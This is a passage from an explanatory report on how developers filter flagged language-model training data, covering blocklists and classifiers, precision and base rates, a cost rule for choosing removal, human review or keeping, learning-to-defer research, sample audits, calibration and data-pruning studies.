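# When flagged training data should be removed automatically and when a person should judge it

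## What happens to a flagged training example

Most language model developers run automatic checks on the text they collect before training starts. The checks look for material that could teach a model something dangerous, material that is illegal and, in labeled data, incorrect labels. They flag examples that might have one of these problems. A person or a rule then has to decide whether each flagged example is used for training, and developers differ considerably in how many of these decisions they leave to software.

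### One article, step by step

Suppose a web crawl picks up a magazine article on how manufacturers make inactivated vaccines and how well these vaccines work against coronaviruses. The article is invented, but the filter in this example is real. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built it in *Deep Ignorance* to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a corpus of 409,935,485 documents.

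Software first checks the article, like every other document, against a blocklist of 6,178 terms, which takes almost no compute. A language model extracted the terms from research papers that experts considered relevant to biological threats, so the list includes many ordinary laboratory terms, such as "bioinformatics". It also includes "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", and any document with two or more blocked terms is flagged. Most of the corpus (91.58%) passed the blocklist and went straight into training.

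The flagged article now goes to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to score each text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. The classifier scores a long document in chunks, and the whole document counts as unsafe if any chunk scores high. A single paragraph on how technicians grow the virus is therefore enough to rule out the vaccine article, even if the other thirty paragraphs are harmless.

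How high is too high? The developer picks a threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, while Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, settled on 0.939 for a filter they built at the AI company Anthropic against information on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Anthropic filter is not therefore ninety times as lenient. Scores from separate classifiers lie on separate scales, and a threshold tells a reader little without the share of documents it removes. (The threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5% of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used in the last phase of training.)

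The developer can then remove the article automatically, have a person review it, correct it or keep it as it is. In automatic removal, a rule or a score triggers the deletion and no person reads the article. In human review, a person, who for this article should probably be a biologist, reads it and decides whether to remove, correct or keep it. In correction, somebody repairs the article, for instance by cutting the paragraph on growing the virus, and it stays in the corpus. Each option takes staff time, loses text or lets some harm through.

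Flagged examples can also be corrected without a person. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering that can redact content as well as remove it, including a step that scrubs sensitive personal information from all the pretraining data. A web page that contains someone's home address can still be useful once the address is removed.

A developer can also skip steps. For most of their corpus, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two blocked terms. Under that rule, the first check would have both flagged and removed the vaccine article.

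### How often a flag is right

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are actually harmful or wrong. Recall is the share of all harmful or wrong examples that the filter flags. A filter can have high recall but very low precision, usually because the base rate, the share of harmful or wrong examples in the original data, is low.

The invented counts below show the results of running one classifier on two corpora of a million documents each. In both, it flags 95% of the harmful documents and 1% of the harmless ones.

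| | Harm in 1 document of 10 | Harm in 1 document of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 95,000 | 950 |
| Harmless documents | 900,000 | 999,000 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 91% | 9% |

Where harm is rare, ten of every eleven flags are mistakes, though the classifier is exactly as good as before. There are simply so many harmless documents that 1% of them outnumbers all the harmful ones. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless documents that the check wrongly flags,

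precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is much smaller than *f*, precision is low whatever the recall.

Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. In the corpus with rare harm, a check that flagged nothing would be correct on 99.9% of the documents, while the classifier in the table is correct on only 99.0%. Google's teaching material for developers advises against measuring accuracy on imbalanced data for this sort of reason. It also explains that precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions as the threshold changes. A higher threshold usually means fewer false alarms and more misses.

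Harmful content is fairly rare on the real web, though how rare depends on the kind. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a prompted language model to label 3 million pages from three web datasets. In Common Crawl, the least processed of the three, the model labeled 4.1% of pages as having toxic content and 0.82% as having content on illegal activities. Because the model makes errors, these figures give little more than an order of magnitude.

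A filter's precision on a test set can differ greatly from its precision on the real corpus. The blocklist that caught the vaccine article had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on a labelled test set. But about 36% of the documents in that set contained the targeted knowledge, and many of the rest were biology papers chosen from nearby topics. The real corpus has a very different mix of documents. If one real document in a hundred contained the knowledge, a list that catches 98% of those and flags 8.42% of all documents would have a precision of about 12%. The true figure is unknown because O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters on the actual corpus. Labelling enough of it was too much work, and they think the false-positive rates are likely high.

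The precision of one filter is known. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that in 2025 it had flagged 1,098,047 items in public web data as possible child sexual abuse material. The company removed all of them before training its models and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. People examined the items only afterwards and confirmed 4,376, a precision of 0.4%.

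The scan compared each file's hash, a digital fingerprint, with those of known abuse images. Such matching can be strict or loose, and *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that the company deliberately chose an "over-inclusive threshold". Even so, the scan wrongly flagged at most about one harmless file in a thousand, since it covered billions of items by Amazon's count. Because almost all of those items were harmless, even this low error rate produced many wrong flags.

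Amazon used the same flag to decide which files to remove from its training data and which to report. Losing a harmless picture from a training set of billions matters little, but a false report of child abuse takes up the time of people trying to find real victims. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon withdrew the 1,093,671 mistaken reports, and people now confirm each detection before the company reports it. In its letter to the Senate, Amazon did not mention returning the harmless files to the training data.

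### Pretraining text and labelled examples

The vaccine article is part of a pretraining corpus, the text from which a model first learns by predicting the next word. Such a corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents that nobody has labelled, so a flag can only be about a document's content.

Later stages of training use far smaller sets, in which each example reflects somebody's judgement. Fine-tuning data pairs a request with an answer worth imitating. Preference data contains two answers to the same request, with the better one marked. Safety-classifier data contains requests and answers labelled harmful or safe, and developers use it to train the software that screens a chatbot's conversations. These sets range from thousands of examples to a million or two. *GSPR* (2025) reports that BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers labelled for safety, has 333,963 samples. *DT-Guard*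 (2026) started with 1,918,565 raw samples for its safety classifier and ended with 450,437 labelled prompts and 361,460 labelled responses.

Safety datasets often include harmful text on purpose. A classifier can't learn to recognise requests for nerve-gas instructions if a filter has removed them all from its training data. A filter that makes sense for a pretraining corpus could therefore ruin a safety dataset. A horrible request labelled "harmful" is a good example there, so a developer wants to know whether a flagged example has the right label.

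### Dangerous, illegal or mislabelled

Developers flag examples for danger, for illegality and for wrong labels, and a reviewer would need different knowledge in each case.

Whether a document is dangerous depends on what a model might learn from it and what someone might then do with that information. The vaccine article is a typical hard case because the same paragraph can help a student and, in principle, someone who wants to poison people. Toxicity is also a matter of degree. Reasonable reviewers will disagree about some of these documents, and more reading time won't always resolve the disagreement.

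Illegal material is simpler to decide on, because an abuse image must be removed whatever a model might have learned from it. The only doubt is whether the match is right. LAION (2024), the organisation behind a widely used public dataset of links to images, removed 2,236 links after checking the dataset against lists of links and hashes from child-protection bodies and the Stanford Internet Observatory. That is far fewer than Amazon's million, but the figures aren't directly comparable because LAION counted matches with its partners' lists, while Amazon counted everything flagged under a loose threshold.

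An example can have the wrong label even when nothing is wrong with its text. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, searched two popular datasets for preference pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, and in HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. At least some of these mismatches come from what the labels mean, not from careless annotation. The PKU label marks the safer of two answers, which may both be bad, and the HH label reflects helpfulness. The annotators arguably labeled correctly for the question they were given, but their labels are wrong for a developer who takes "rejected" to mean "unsafe".

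Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge every answer and discarded all pairs that did not fit. The two datasets held 92,840 pairs in total, and based on those percentages, at most about 14,000 (15%) can have remained. Some of the discarded pairs could not be fixed for this purpose, since a model can't learn to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones from two safe answers. But a pair with reversed labels can be fixed by swapping them.

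People who check labels do not always agree with the labels or with one another. *GSPR* reports that GPT-4 labelled the prompts in WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, and that human annotators who audited 500 samples agreed with over 90% of the prompt labels. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a later group of annotators agreed with only 72.5%. They moved 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The gap may come from the choice of prompts or from how the researchers asked the question, but it is too wide to ignore. Annotators disagreed with the labels more often on adversarial prompts, in which the writer disguises a harmful request as an innocent one. They judged 18.7% of the adversarial prompts labelled safe to be harmful, compared with 7.0% of the plain prompts labelled safe.

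### "Review" by another model

In this literature, "review" and "escalation" can refer to automatic steps. O'Brien and colleagues write that the blocklist "escalated" documents to a classifier for "review". EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the research group's plain-language account of the same project, mentions a "review layer", and only the words before that phrase make clear that the layer is machine learning. A diagram in the conference version, *Deep Ignorance* (2026), shows two sentences going through this escalation, one about covering one's cough and one about creating a pathogen. The filter keeps one and removes the other without a person reading either. Adding a second classifier often raises precision, but the removal is still automatic.

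In a sample audit, people judge some of a filter's decisions to measure or adjust the filter, and leave the other cases to the software. Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents their filter had flagged and found that these matched the information they wanted to remove. This is decent evidence about the filter's precision but not about its recall, because the flagged documents don't include the ones the filter missed.

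The clearest example of human review in the strict sense is GuardZoo, a safety dataset. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) gathered 32,460 conversations from nine older datasets and had three language models from separate companies label each one afresh. They kept the models' label for the 20,133 conversations where all three agreed on whether the conversation was safe and, if it was not, on the kind of harm. Human annotators read each of the other 12,327 alongside the written definitions and gave it a final label. Nobody checked the labels on which the three models agreed, so an error common to all three would have stayed in the dataset.

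Reading those 12,327 conversations at a minute each would take about 205 hours, which a small team can finish in a couple of weeks. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* flagged about 34.5 million pretraining documents, which would take 575,000 hours at the same pace. No developer will pay for that much reading to recover wrongly flagged documents, such as an article about vaccines. A developer therefore has to decide which flagged examples justify a person's time, and consider what it loses when nobody reviews the others.

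## A cost rule for choosing between removal, review and keeping

Reviewing a flagged example is worthwhile when the review costs less than the mistakes it prevents. A developer can turn this into a rule with six numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the example is harmful (or, in labelled data, wrong)
- *H*, the cost of keeping the example if it is harmful
- *V*, the value lost by removing the example if it is good
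- *c*, the cost of a review
- *a*, the share of good examples that the reviewer wrongly removes
- *b*, the share of harmful examples that the reviewer wrongly keeps

All the costs need a common unit, such as dollars. *V* is hard to estimate and *H* is harder, since nobody knows how much harm results when a model learns one more paragraph about growing viruses. Rough guesses are still useful, because the rule often gives the same answer across a wide range of estimates.

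### Deriving the rule

Removal costs nothing if the example was harmful and *V* if it was good, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*V*. Keeping the example costs *pH* on average. With review, the developer pays *c* every time and also pays for the reviewer's mistakes, which makes the expected cost

*c* + *pbH* + (1 − *p*)*aV*.

The developer then chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, describes the same principle for classifiers in general and notes that it can mean acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a very large card payment that is probably legitimate. A developer without reviewers should remove a document whenever *p* is above *V*/(*V* + *H*). If *H* is a hundred times *V*, the threshold is about 1%, and most of what the developer removes may well be harmless.

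Review is cheaper than removal when

*c* + *pbH* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*V*.

The left side is the price of the review plus the harm that the reviewer lets through, and the right side is the value of the good examples that the reviewer saves. Review is cheaper than keeping when

*c* + (1 − *p*)*aV* < *p*(1 − *b*)*H*,

so here the harm that the reviewer catches has to outweigh the price of the review and the good examples lost by mistake.

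Suppose a flagged example has a 30% chance of being harmful, *H* is 100, a review costs 0.5, and the reviewer misjudges 10% of harmful examples and 10% of harmless ones. The table gives the expected costs for two values of *V*.

| | *V* = 1 | *V* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | 0.7 | 35 |
| Keep | 30 | 30 |
| Review | 3.57 | 7 |
| Cheapest option | Remove | Review |

An ordinary web page in a pretraining corpus might have a *V* of 1. Such pages should be removed when flagged, even though seven in ten of the flagged pages are fine. A carefully written example of a rare kind of request in a small safety dataset might have a *V* of 50. Removing that example unread would be the worst of the three options, and a developer with no reviewers should keep it.

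With the other numbers fixed, removal costs least until *V* reaches about 5.6, and review costs least from there until *V* reaches about 379. Above that, even a 10% chance of wrongly losing a good example costs too much, so the developer should keep the example without review.

Solving the rule for *p* gives the range in which review is the best choice. When *V* is 50, that range is 6% to 81%. When *V* is 1, it is only 0.7% to 3.7%, so reviewers should see only documents that are very probably harmless, and software should remove any that are more suspicious.

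For a cheap enough document, review never pays. It helps most where removing and keeping cost the same, and even there it is worthwhile only if

*c* < (1 − *a* − *b*)*VH*/(*V* + *H*).

When *H* is much larger than *V*, the right side is close to (1 − *a* − *b*)*V*. With 10% errors in each direction, a review therefore has to cost less than about 80% of what the document is worth. At $30 an hour, a minute of reading costs 50 cents, so the document must be worth at least 63 cents. If 400 million documents were each worth that much, the corpus would be worth about $250 million. A value of 63 cents seems far too high for an average web page, especially since the developer could replace most pages with similar ones.

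### Why a careful reader can be worse than deletion

In the low-value case, review costs 3.57 units, of which 3 come from harmful examples that the reviewer wrongly keeps. A perfect reviewer would lower the cost to 0.5, below the 0.7 for removal. The reviewer's errors, rather than the cost of their time, therefore rule out review in this case.

The cost of removal does not depend on *H*, because a model can't learn from a deleted document. The cost of review rises with *H* if reviewers miss anything. So for any miss rate above zero, removal costs less than review once the severity is high enough, even for valuable documents.

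In the high-value case, that level is about *H* = 1,030. If *H* is 2,000, review costs 64 and removal still costs 35. Making reviews free would raise the level only to 1,050, but reducing the reviewers' miss rate to 1% would raise it to more than 10,000.

A developer might miss fewer harmful examples by having a second person read everything the first would keep, and removing whatever either objects to. If their mistakes are independent, the pair misses 1% of the harmful examples and wrongly removes 19% of the good ones. With *H* at 2,000 and *V* at 50, the expected cost falls to about 13.5, well below the cost of removal. But people's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. For example, two general annotators will probably both miss a danger that only a virologist would recognise.

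### From the reject option to learning to defer

Chow studied this trade-off in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can decline to classify an input. Researchers call this a reject option, where "reject" means leaving the decision to someone else, not removing the input. A system that declines more often makes fewer errors on the inputs it does classify, but leaves more work for others.

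*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple form of Chow's rule for two classes. If an error costs 1 and declining costs *c*, the system should decline whenever the probability of the positive class is between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.2, it classifies inputs whose probability is below 20% or above 80% and declines the rest. The cost rule reduces to this form if *H* and *V* are both 1 and reviewers are perfect.

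Chow's rule assigns a constant penalty to declining to decide, whoever takes over. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the constant with the actual losses of the person who decides next, a method they called "learning to defer". They proved that the two methods are equivalent if that person's expected loss is the same on every case, which it usually isn't. In their example, a melanoma detector is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. A model with an ordinary reject option would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

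For training data, *a* and *b* should therefore vary with the kind of document. An annotator who is excellent at judging insults may be nearly useless on virology. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists later methods that choose among several experts, which would suit a developer who has both general annotators and a few biologists.

When all errors are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* and built a training method around it. They tested the method on a set of small photographs with a simulated average human annotator. The annotator alone was right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system was right 96.3% of the time. The model decided about half of the images itself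 and got 99.2% of those right.

Mozannar and Sontag also tested deferral on 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The model alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 23 percentage points. This gap was only 3 points for the simulated reviewer, but 45 points for the combined system when a standard method based on confidence scores chose which tweets to defer. Their own method was not significantly better on this measure. Adding fair reviewers to a filter therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole process becomes fairer, so developers have to measure its final decisions for each group.

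*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) gives some evidence, from labelling for online shops, that a stronger model may not be able to replace the person. The system sent 305 of 1,405 test items (21.7%) to people. On those items, a direct model was right 40% of the time and a reasoning model only 34%, compared with 75% to 80% on the other items. Both models were wrong on about half of the items sent to people. Even choosing the better model for every item would have given only 79.1% accuracy over the whole test set.

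### A test with content moderators

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, applied a cost rule in content moderation to decide whether to trust a language model's label for each item or escalate the item to a person. They used 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in twelve languages, with human labels as the standard. They tested nine language models on the videos and reported text results for seven of them.

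For each language model, Bachar and colleagues trained a small second model to predict whether a label was correct. Its inputs included the language model's probabilities for the possible labels, its reported confidence, and any outputs marking the evidence as inconclusive or the case as not covered by the policy. If the predicted chance of a correct label fell below a threshold, the system escalated the item. They compared this system with three simple baselines that used only the label probabilities, and with accepting every label from the language model.

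They estimated the cost of an undetected error from the business lost when customers leave, and priced a review at about 64% of that cost. The table gives some of their results in dollars. All the figures come from their own cost measure.

| Language model and data | Always trust | Best baseline | Trained predictor | Reviews, baseline → predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, texts | 127 | 132 | 38 | 331 → 148 |
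| gemini-2.5-flash-lite, texts | 127 | 122 | 77 | 315 → 227 |
| gpt-4o-mini, videos | 42 | 37 | 22 | 107 → 80 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite, videos | 42 | 80 | 45 | 162 → 64 |

For gpt-4o-mini on texts, the predictor cut the cost by 71% compared with the best baseline. The gains on videos were less consistent, and for two of the nine language models even the trained predictor cost more than using no reviewers.

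The savings are doubtful, however. The test set for texts contained 150 errors, so a total of $127 for always trusting the model implies about 85 cents per error and 54 cents per review. At that price, the 148 reviews alone cost about $80, so the total can't be $38. The discrepancy comes from the cost formula, which leaves out the cost of each caught error and then also subtracts it. Elkan had warned about this sort of mistake, in which people measure costs against different baselines.

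Counting each caught error once gives a total of roughly $120, only slightly less than the $127 for always trusting the model. The gain is small because a review costs 64% as much as an error, so under the cost rule even a perfect reviewer is worth calling only when the label has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The trained predictor's advantage over the baselines holds up better, since it needed fewer than half as many reviews and seems to have caught a similar number of errors.

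### How much reading a developer can afford

A developer also needs enough people to review the flagged documents. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 8.42% of documents. At that rate, a hypothetical pretraining corpus of 400 million documents would have 33.7 million flagged. Reading them at a minute each would take about 280 person-years of 2,000 hours and, at $30 an hour, cost nearly $17 million. A minute is optimistic for a scientific paper, and at ten minutes per document the job would take about 2,800 person-years.

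Now take a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples, of which a check flags 5%. Reading those 2,500 examples at the same pace takes about 42 hours and costs $1,250. One person can do it in a week or so. Each example is also likely to matter more, since it makes up a share of its dataset 8,000 times as large as a document's share of the pretraining corpus. (The value of an example won't rise in exact proportion to its share, but it should rise.)

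Many developers will have some reviewers but too few. Ten people working for a year could read about 3.6% of the flagged pretraining documents. Under the cost rule, they should read the documents for which removing and keeping both have high expected costs, and these are often not the ones with the highest scores. For example, with *V* at 50 and *H* at 100, removing a document that is 95% likely to be harmful has an expected cost of 2.5. Giving it to a reviewer has an expected cost of almost 10 from mistakes alone, so software should delete it.

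Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar idea on 720 answers, half of them wrong, to questions about finance and science. They simulated a reviewer with time for 144 answers and compared two queues. The first was ordered by how likely each answer was to be wrong. The second was also ordered by how easily the available evidence would allow a correction and how serious the error was. Almost all the answers the reviewer reached in either queue were wrong, but the reviewer could correct only about 43 in the first queue, compared with 102 in the second.

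Despite this gain, the second queue left more of the serious errors unread, because those tended to be harder to fix, and it left out every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. Park and colleagues planted the errors themselves, assigned a fixed ease of repair to each type, and used no human reviewers. The experiment shows that the order of the queue can matter a great deal even when the amount of reading stays the same, but it doesn't establish how large the effect would be with real reviewers.

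Reviewer capacity also changes over time. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. They show that fixed thresholds work badly when the load varies. The queue overflows in busy periods, and in quiet periods reviewers sit idle while software misjudges posts they could have checked. Their algorithm sends a post to a person only if the expected loss from leaving it to software is greater than the estimated loss from delaying the review of other posts.

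Decisions about a training corpus can wait longer than decisions about a live post, but a developer with a release date still has limited reviewer hours. The developer can apply the same idea by raising *c* until the documents that qualify for review just fill those hours. *c* then includes both the reviewer's wage and the value of reading other documents instead.

### What a sample audit buys

If auditors pick flagged documents at random for a sample audit, the share they find harmful is an estimate of the filter's precision. For a sample of *n* documents with a precision of *q*, the 95% margin of error is about

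1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*).

Reviewing a sample of 400 flagged documents takes less than seven hours at a minute each. The margin of error on the filter's estimated precision is then at most 4.9 percentage points, or 2.9 points if the precision is near 90%. The margin barely depends on how many documents the filter flagged, so a sample of 400 works about as well for 33.7 million flags as for 100,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many documents.

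The developer can then use the precision as *p* in the cost rule. Sampling each of several score ranges separately works better, because documents just above the threshold are usually less likely to be harmful than those with the highest scores. The developer can then choose removal, review or keeping for each range.

A larger sample won't correct for auditors' mistakes. If the true precision is 9% and auditors mislabel 10% of harmful examples and 10% of harmless ones, they will call about 17% of the sample harmful. A developer who knows the error rates can correct the estimate by subtracting *a* from the measured share and dividing the result by 1 − *a* − *b*, where *a* is the share of harmless examples that auditors call harmful and *b* is the share of harmful examples they call harmless.

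Rare groups need to be sampled separately. If Welsh documents make up 1% of the flags, a random sample of 400 will contain about four of them. The filter could delete thousands of harmless Welsh documents without visibly changing the overall precision. To get a margin of error of 5 percentage points for Welsh, the developer has to draw a separate sample of about 400 flagged Welsh documents. The same applies to any other language or subject where an unusual error rate would matter.

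Missed harm is harder to measure because, as Lykouris and Weng point out, posts that software doesn't send to a reviewer never get a human label. An auditor therefore has to sample the unflagged documents, where harm is rare. If one in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 400 will contain no harmful documents about two times in three. Even when a sample that size contains none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would mean 2.7 million missed documents in the illustrative corpus.

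To measure a rate of one in a thousand to within a fifth of its value, auditors would have to read about 96,000 documents, which takes 1,600 hours. They can reduce the work by sampling more heavily among documents that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to match. But this helps only if the score is related to the harm that the filter misses. If the filter doesn't recognise a kind of harm at all, auditors are likely to find it only with a large random sample.

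### Where the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule needs the probability that a document is harmful, which a filter's score may not equal. Anthropic's filter removed documents at a score of 0.939, for instance, but that score need not mean a 94% chance of harm. Scores are calibrated if they match the actual rate of harm, so that about 80% of documents scoring 0.8 are harmful. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models that screen chatbot conversations on twelve benchmarks, measuring the average gap between each model's confidence and its accuracy. The smallest gap for any model was 14.4 percentage points on users' requests and 11.4 on chatbots' answers. Several models made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

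These are older models, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But overconfidence matters for the cost rule because an overconfident filter gives extreme scores to doubtful examples. Those examples then fall outside the range for review, so software removes or keeps them and reviewers have no chance to catch the filter's mistakes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Liu and colleagues reduced the gaps by rescaling the scores, which usually requires some labelled examples that a sample audit can supply.

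A calibrated score can also be wrong when the data change. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on a test set in which 36% of the documents are harmful, and it gives a document a score of 0.9. In a corpus where only 1% are harmful, the same score means a probability of about 14%, by Elkan's formula for changes in the base rate. With *V* at 50 and *H* at 100, the developer would remove the document at a probability of 90% but review it at 14%. The formula assumes that the test set and the corpus contain the same kinds of harmful documents and the same kinds of harmless ones, which is unlikely if the test set is mostly biology papers and the corpus is mostly the ordinary web.

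Some documents are unlike anything in the filter's training data. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish this novelty from ambiguity, where a familiar kind of input could belong to either class. Most classifiers are trained only to tell the classes apart, so their scores can reveal ambiguity but are a poor guide to novelty. For example, a filter trained on English articles may give a confident score to a table of laboratory data in Korean. The developer therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar documents before applying the rule.

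The rule also assumes that each document's *V* and *H* don't depend on what else is in the corpus, which can be wrong even when the probabilities are perfect. Removing one article on vaccines loses almost nothing if ten thousand others remain. But if the filter flags all of them for the same reason, the rule will remove every one as nearly worthless, and the model will learn little about vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues seem to have had a related concern. They replaced filtered documents with others that their blocklist had flagged but their classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

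Harm depends on the rest of the corpus too. Suppose the web crawl contains twenty copies of the same dangerous protocol and one copy is enough for the model to learn it. Removing only one copy doesn't prevent that, so *H* is close to zero for each copy judged on its own, and the rule keeps all twenty. Sending each copy to a different reviewer isn't safe either. If each reviewer independently misses 10% of harmful documents, there is an 88% chance that at least one copy gets through.

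The developer can group duplicates first and apply the rule once to the whole group, so that one review covers all twenty documents. Documents that are merely about the same subject are harder to group, because the value of each depends on how many of the others the developer keeps.

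## What data-pruning theory and scaling studies say about discarding examples

How much a model loses when a developer removes a good document depends on the rest of the training data. Researchers have measured this in studies of data pruning, the removal of part of a dataset before training, usually to save computing time. Most of the examples they remove are harmless and correct, so their results help a developer estimate *V*, the value lost by removing a good example, but are little help in estimating *H*, the damage done by keeping a harmful one.

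### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its training data, size or compute grows. For data it is usually a power law,

error = *A* × *P*^(−*ν*),

where *P* is the number of training examples, and researchers fit the constants *A* and *ν* to the results of real training runs. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, cite an exponent *ν* of 0.095 for a large language model. With that exponent, ten times as much text reduces the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, by only about 20%.

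The same formula gives a rough estimate that deleting a random half of the text raises the loss by about 7%, and that deleting a random 8.42%, the share that the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist flagged, raises it by less than 1%. A blocklist targets particular subjects rather than removing documents at random, so the loss on those subjects could rise much more.

If ten times the data helps so little, many examples must be nearly redundant. Sorscher and colleagues asked how much a developer could gain by choosing which examples to discard.

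### Hard and easy examples in a simple model

They worked out the answer for the perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers. A perceptron multiplies each of the *N* numbers describing an input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. Its weights define a flat boundary that separates "yes" from "no" in the space of possible inputs.

In their model, a "teacher" perceptron labels *P* random inputs, and a "student" perceptron tries to recover the teacher's boundary from them. The pruning works as follows:

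1. Train a "probe" perceptron briefly on all the data.
2. Compute each example's margin, which is its distance from the probe's boundary, with a minus sign if the probe gets the label wrong. Examples with large margins are easy and those with small margins are hard.
3. Keep a chosen fraction of the examples, such as the hardest 20%.
4. Train a new student on those alone.

Which examples are best to keep depends on how large *P* is compared with *N*. When data is abundant, the student should learn from the hardest examples, because it can easily find the boundary's rough position and only examples close to the boundary help refine it. When data is scarce, keeping the hardest examples is worse than choosing at random, because the student hasn't yet learned the rough position and easy examples are better for learning it.

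Without pruning, the student's error falls in proportion to 1/*P*. If the developer always keeps the same fraction of hard examples, the error falls faster at first but eventually returns to that rate. If the developer keeps a smaller and smaller fraction as the original dataset grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. Sorscher and colleagues call this beating power-law scaling. Someone still has to collect and label the much larger original dataset, so the saving is in training time.

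The exponential result also depends on an accurate probe. If the probe's boundary is tilted 10 degrees from the teacher's, the two disagree on 5.6% (10/180) of random inputs, and a student with plenty of data gains nothing from keeping less than 24% of it. At 20 degrees, or 11% disagreement, the limit is 46%. A score that is right about nine times in ten is therefore good enough to discard roughly half the data, but not 95% of it.

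### Tests on images, and what happened to the classes

Sorscher and colleagues then trained neural networks on three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house numbers) and ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes). On all three, pruning made error fall faster with dataset size than a power law would. On CIFAR-10, the better strategy also switched from keeping easy images to keeping hard ones as the dataset grew, which the perceptron theory had predicted.

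In practice, the gains on ImageNet were modest. The table shows how often the right class was among a network's five best guesses after pruning with some of the difficulty scores tested. A network trained on the full dataset reached 90.8%.

| Images to keep chosen by | 80% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| Memorisation (how much a network needs the image itself to get its label right) | 90.7% | 89.0% |
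| Prototypes (distance from the nearest cluster of similar images) | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| EL2N (size of the network's error early in training) | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| DDD (how many of ten networks misclassify the image) | 89.1% | 88.5% |

Training the same network twice can change the result by about half a point, so some of these differences may be luck. Pruning with any of the scores did not beat training on the full dataset at any size. Pruning worked much better for fine-tuning, where a network already trained on a larger image collection did as well with 10% of CIFAR-10 as with all of it.

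Pruning by any of the scores, rather than at random, also made the classes more unequal in size. Nearly all the images in some classes had low scores and nearly all in others had high ones, so a single threshold removed far more from some classes than from others, and accuracy suffered. Sorscher and colleagues therefore made sure each class kept at least half the images it would have kept if all classes had been pruned equally. With this minimum in place and 80% of the images kept, accuracy on individual classes stayed close to that from training on the full dataset, though it fell very slightly on the classes that were hardest to begin with.

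*DRoP* (2024) reports larger gaps. It measured accuracy on the worst class as well as on average, and found that leading pruning methods with good average accuracy made the differences between classes much worse. It also cites earlier work in which light pruning that kept 80–90% of the data helped the weakest classes. The damage seems to depend on how much data a developer removes and whether anything protects the small classes. A minimum number of examples per class is easy to set on ImageNet, where every image has a class. In a pretraining corpus, the developer would first have to sort the documents by language or subject.

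### When the labels or the pruner are wrong

Sorscher and colleagues assumed perfect labels, which a developer cleaning up a dataset doesn't have. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, studied a similar model in which both the labeller and the pruner can make mistakes. Each has its own decision boundary and gets more examples wrong the further that boundary tilts from the true one.

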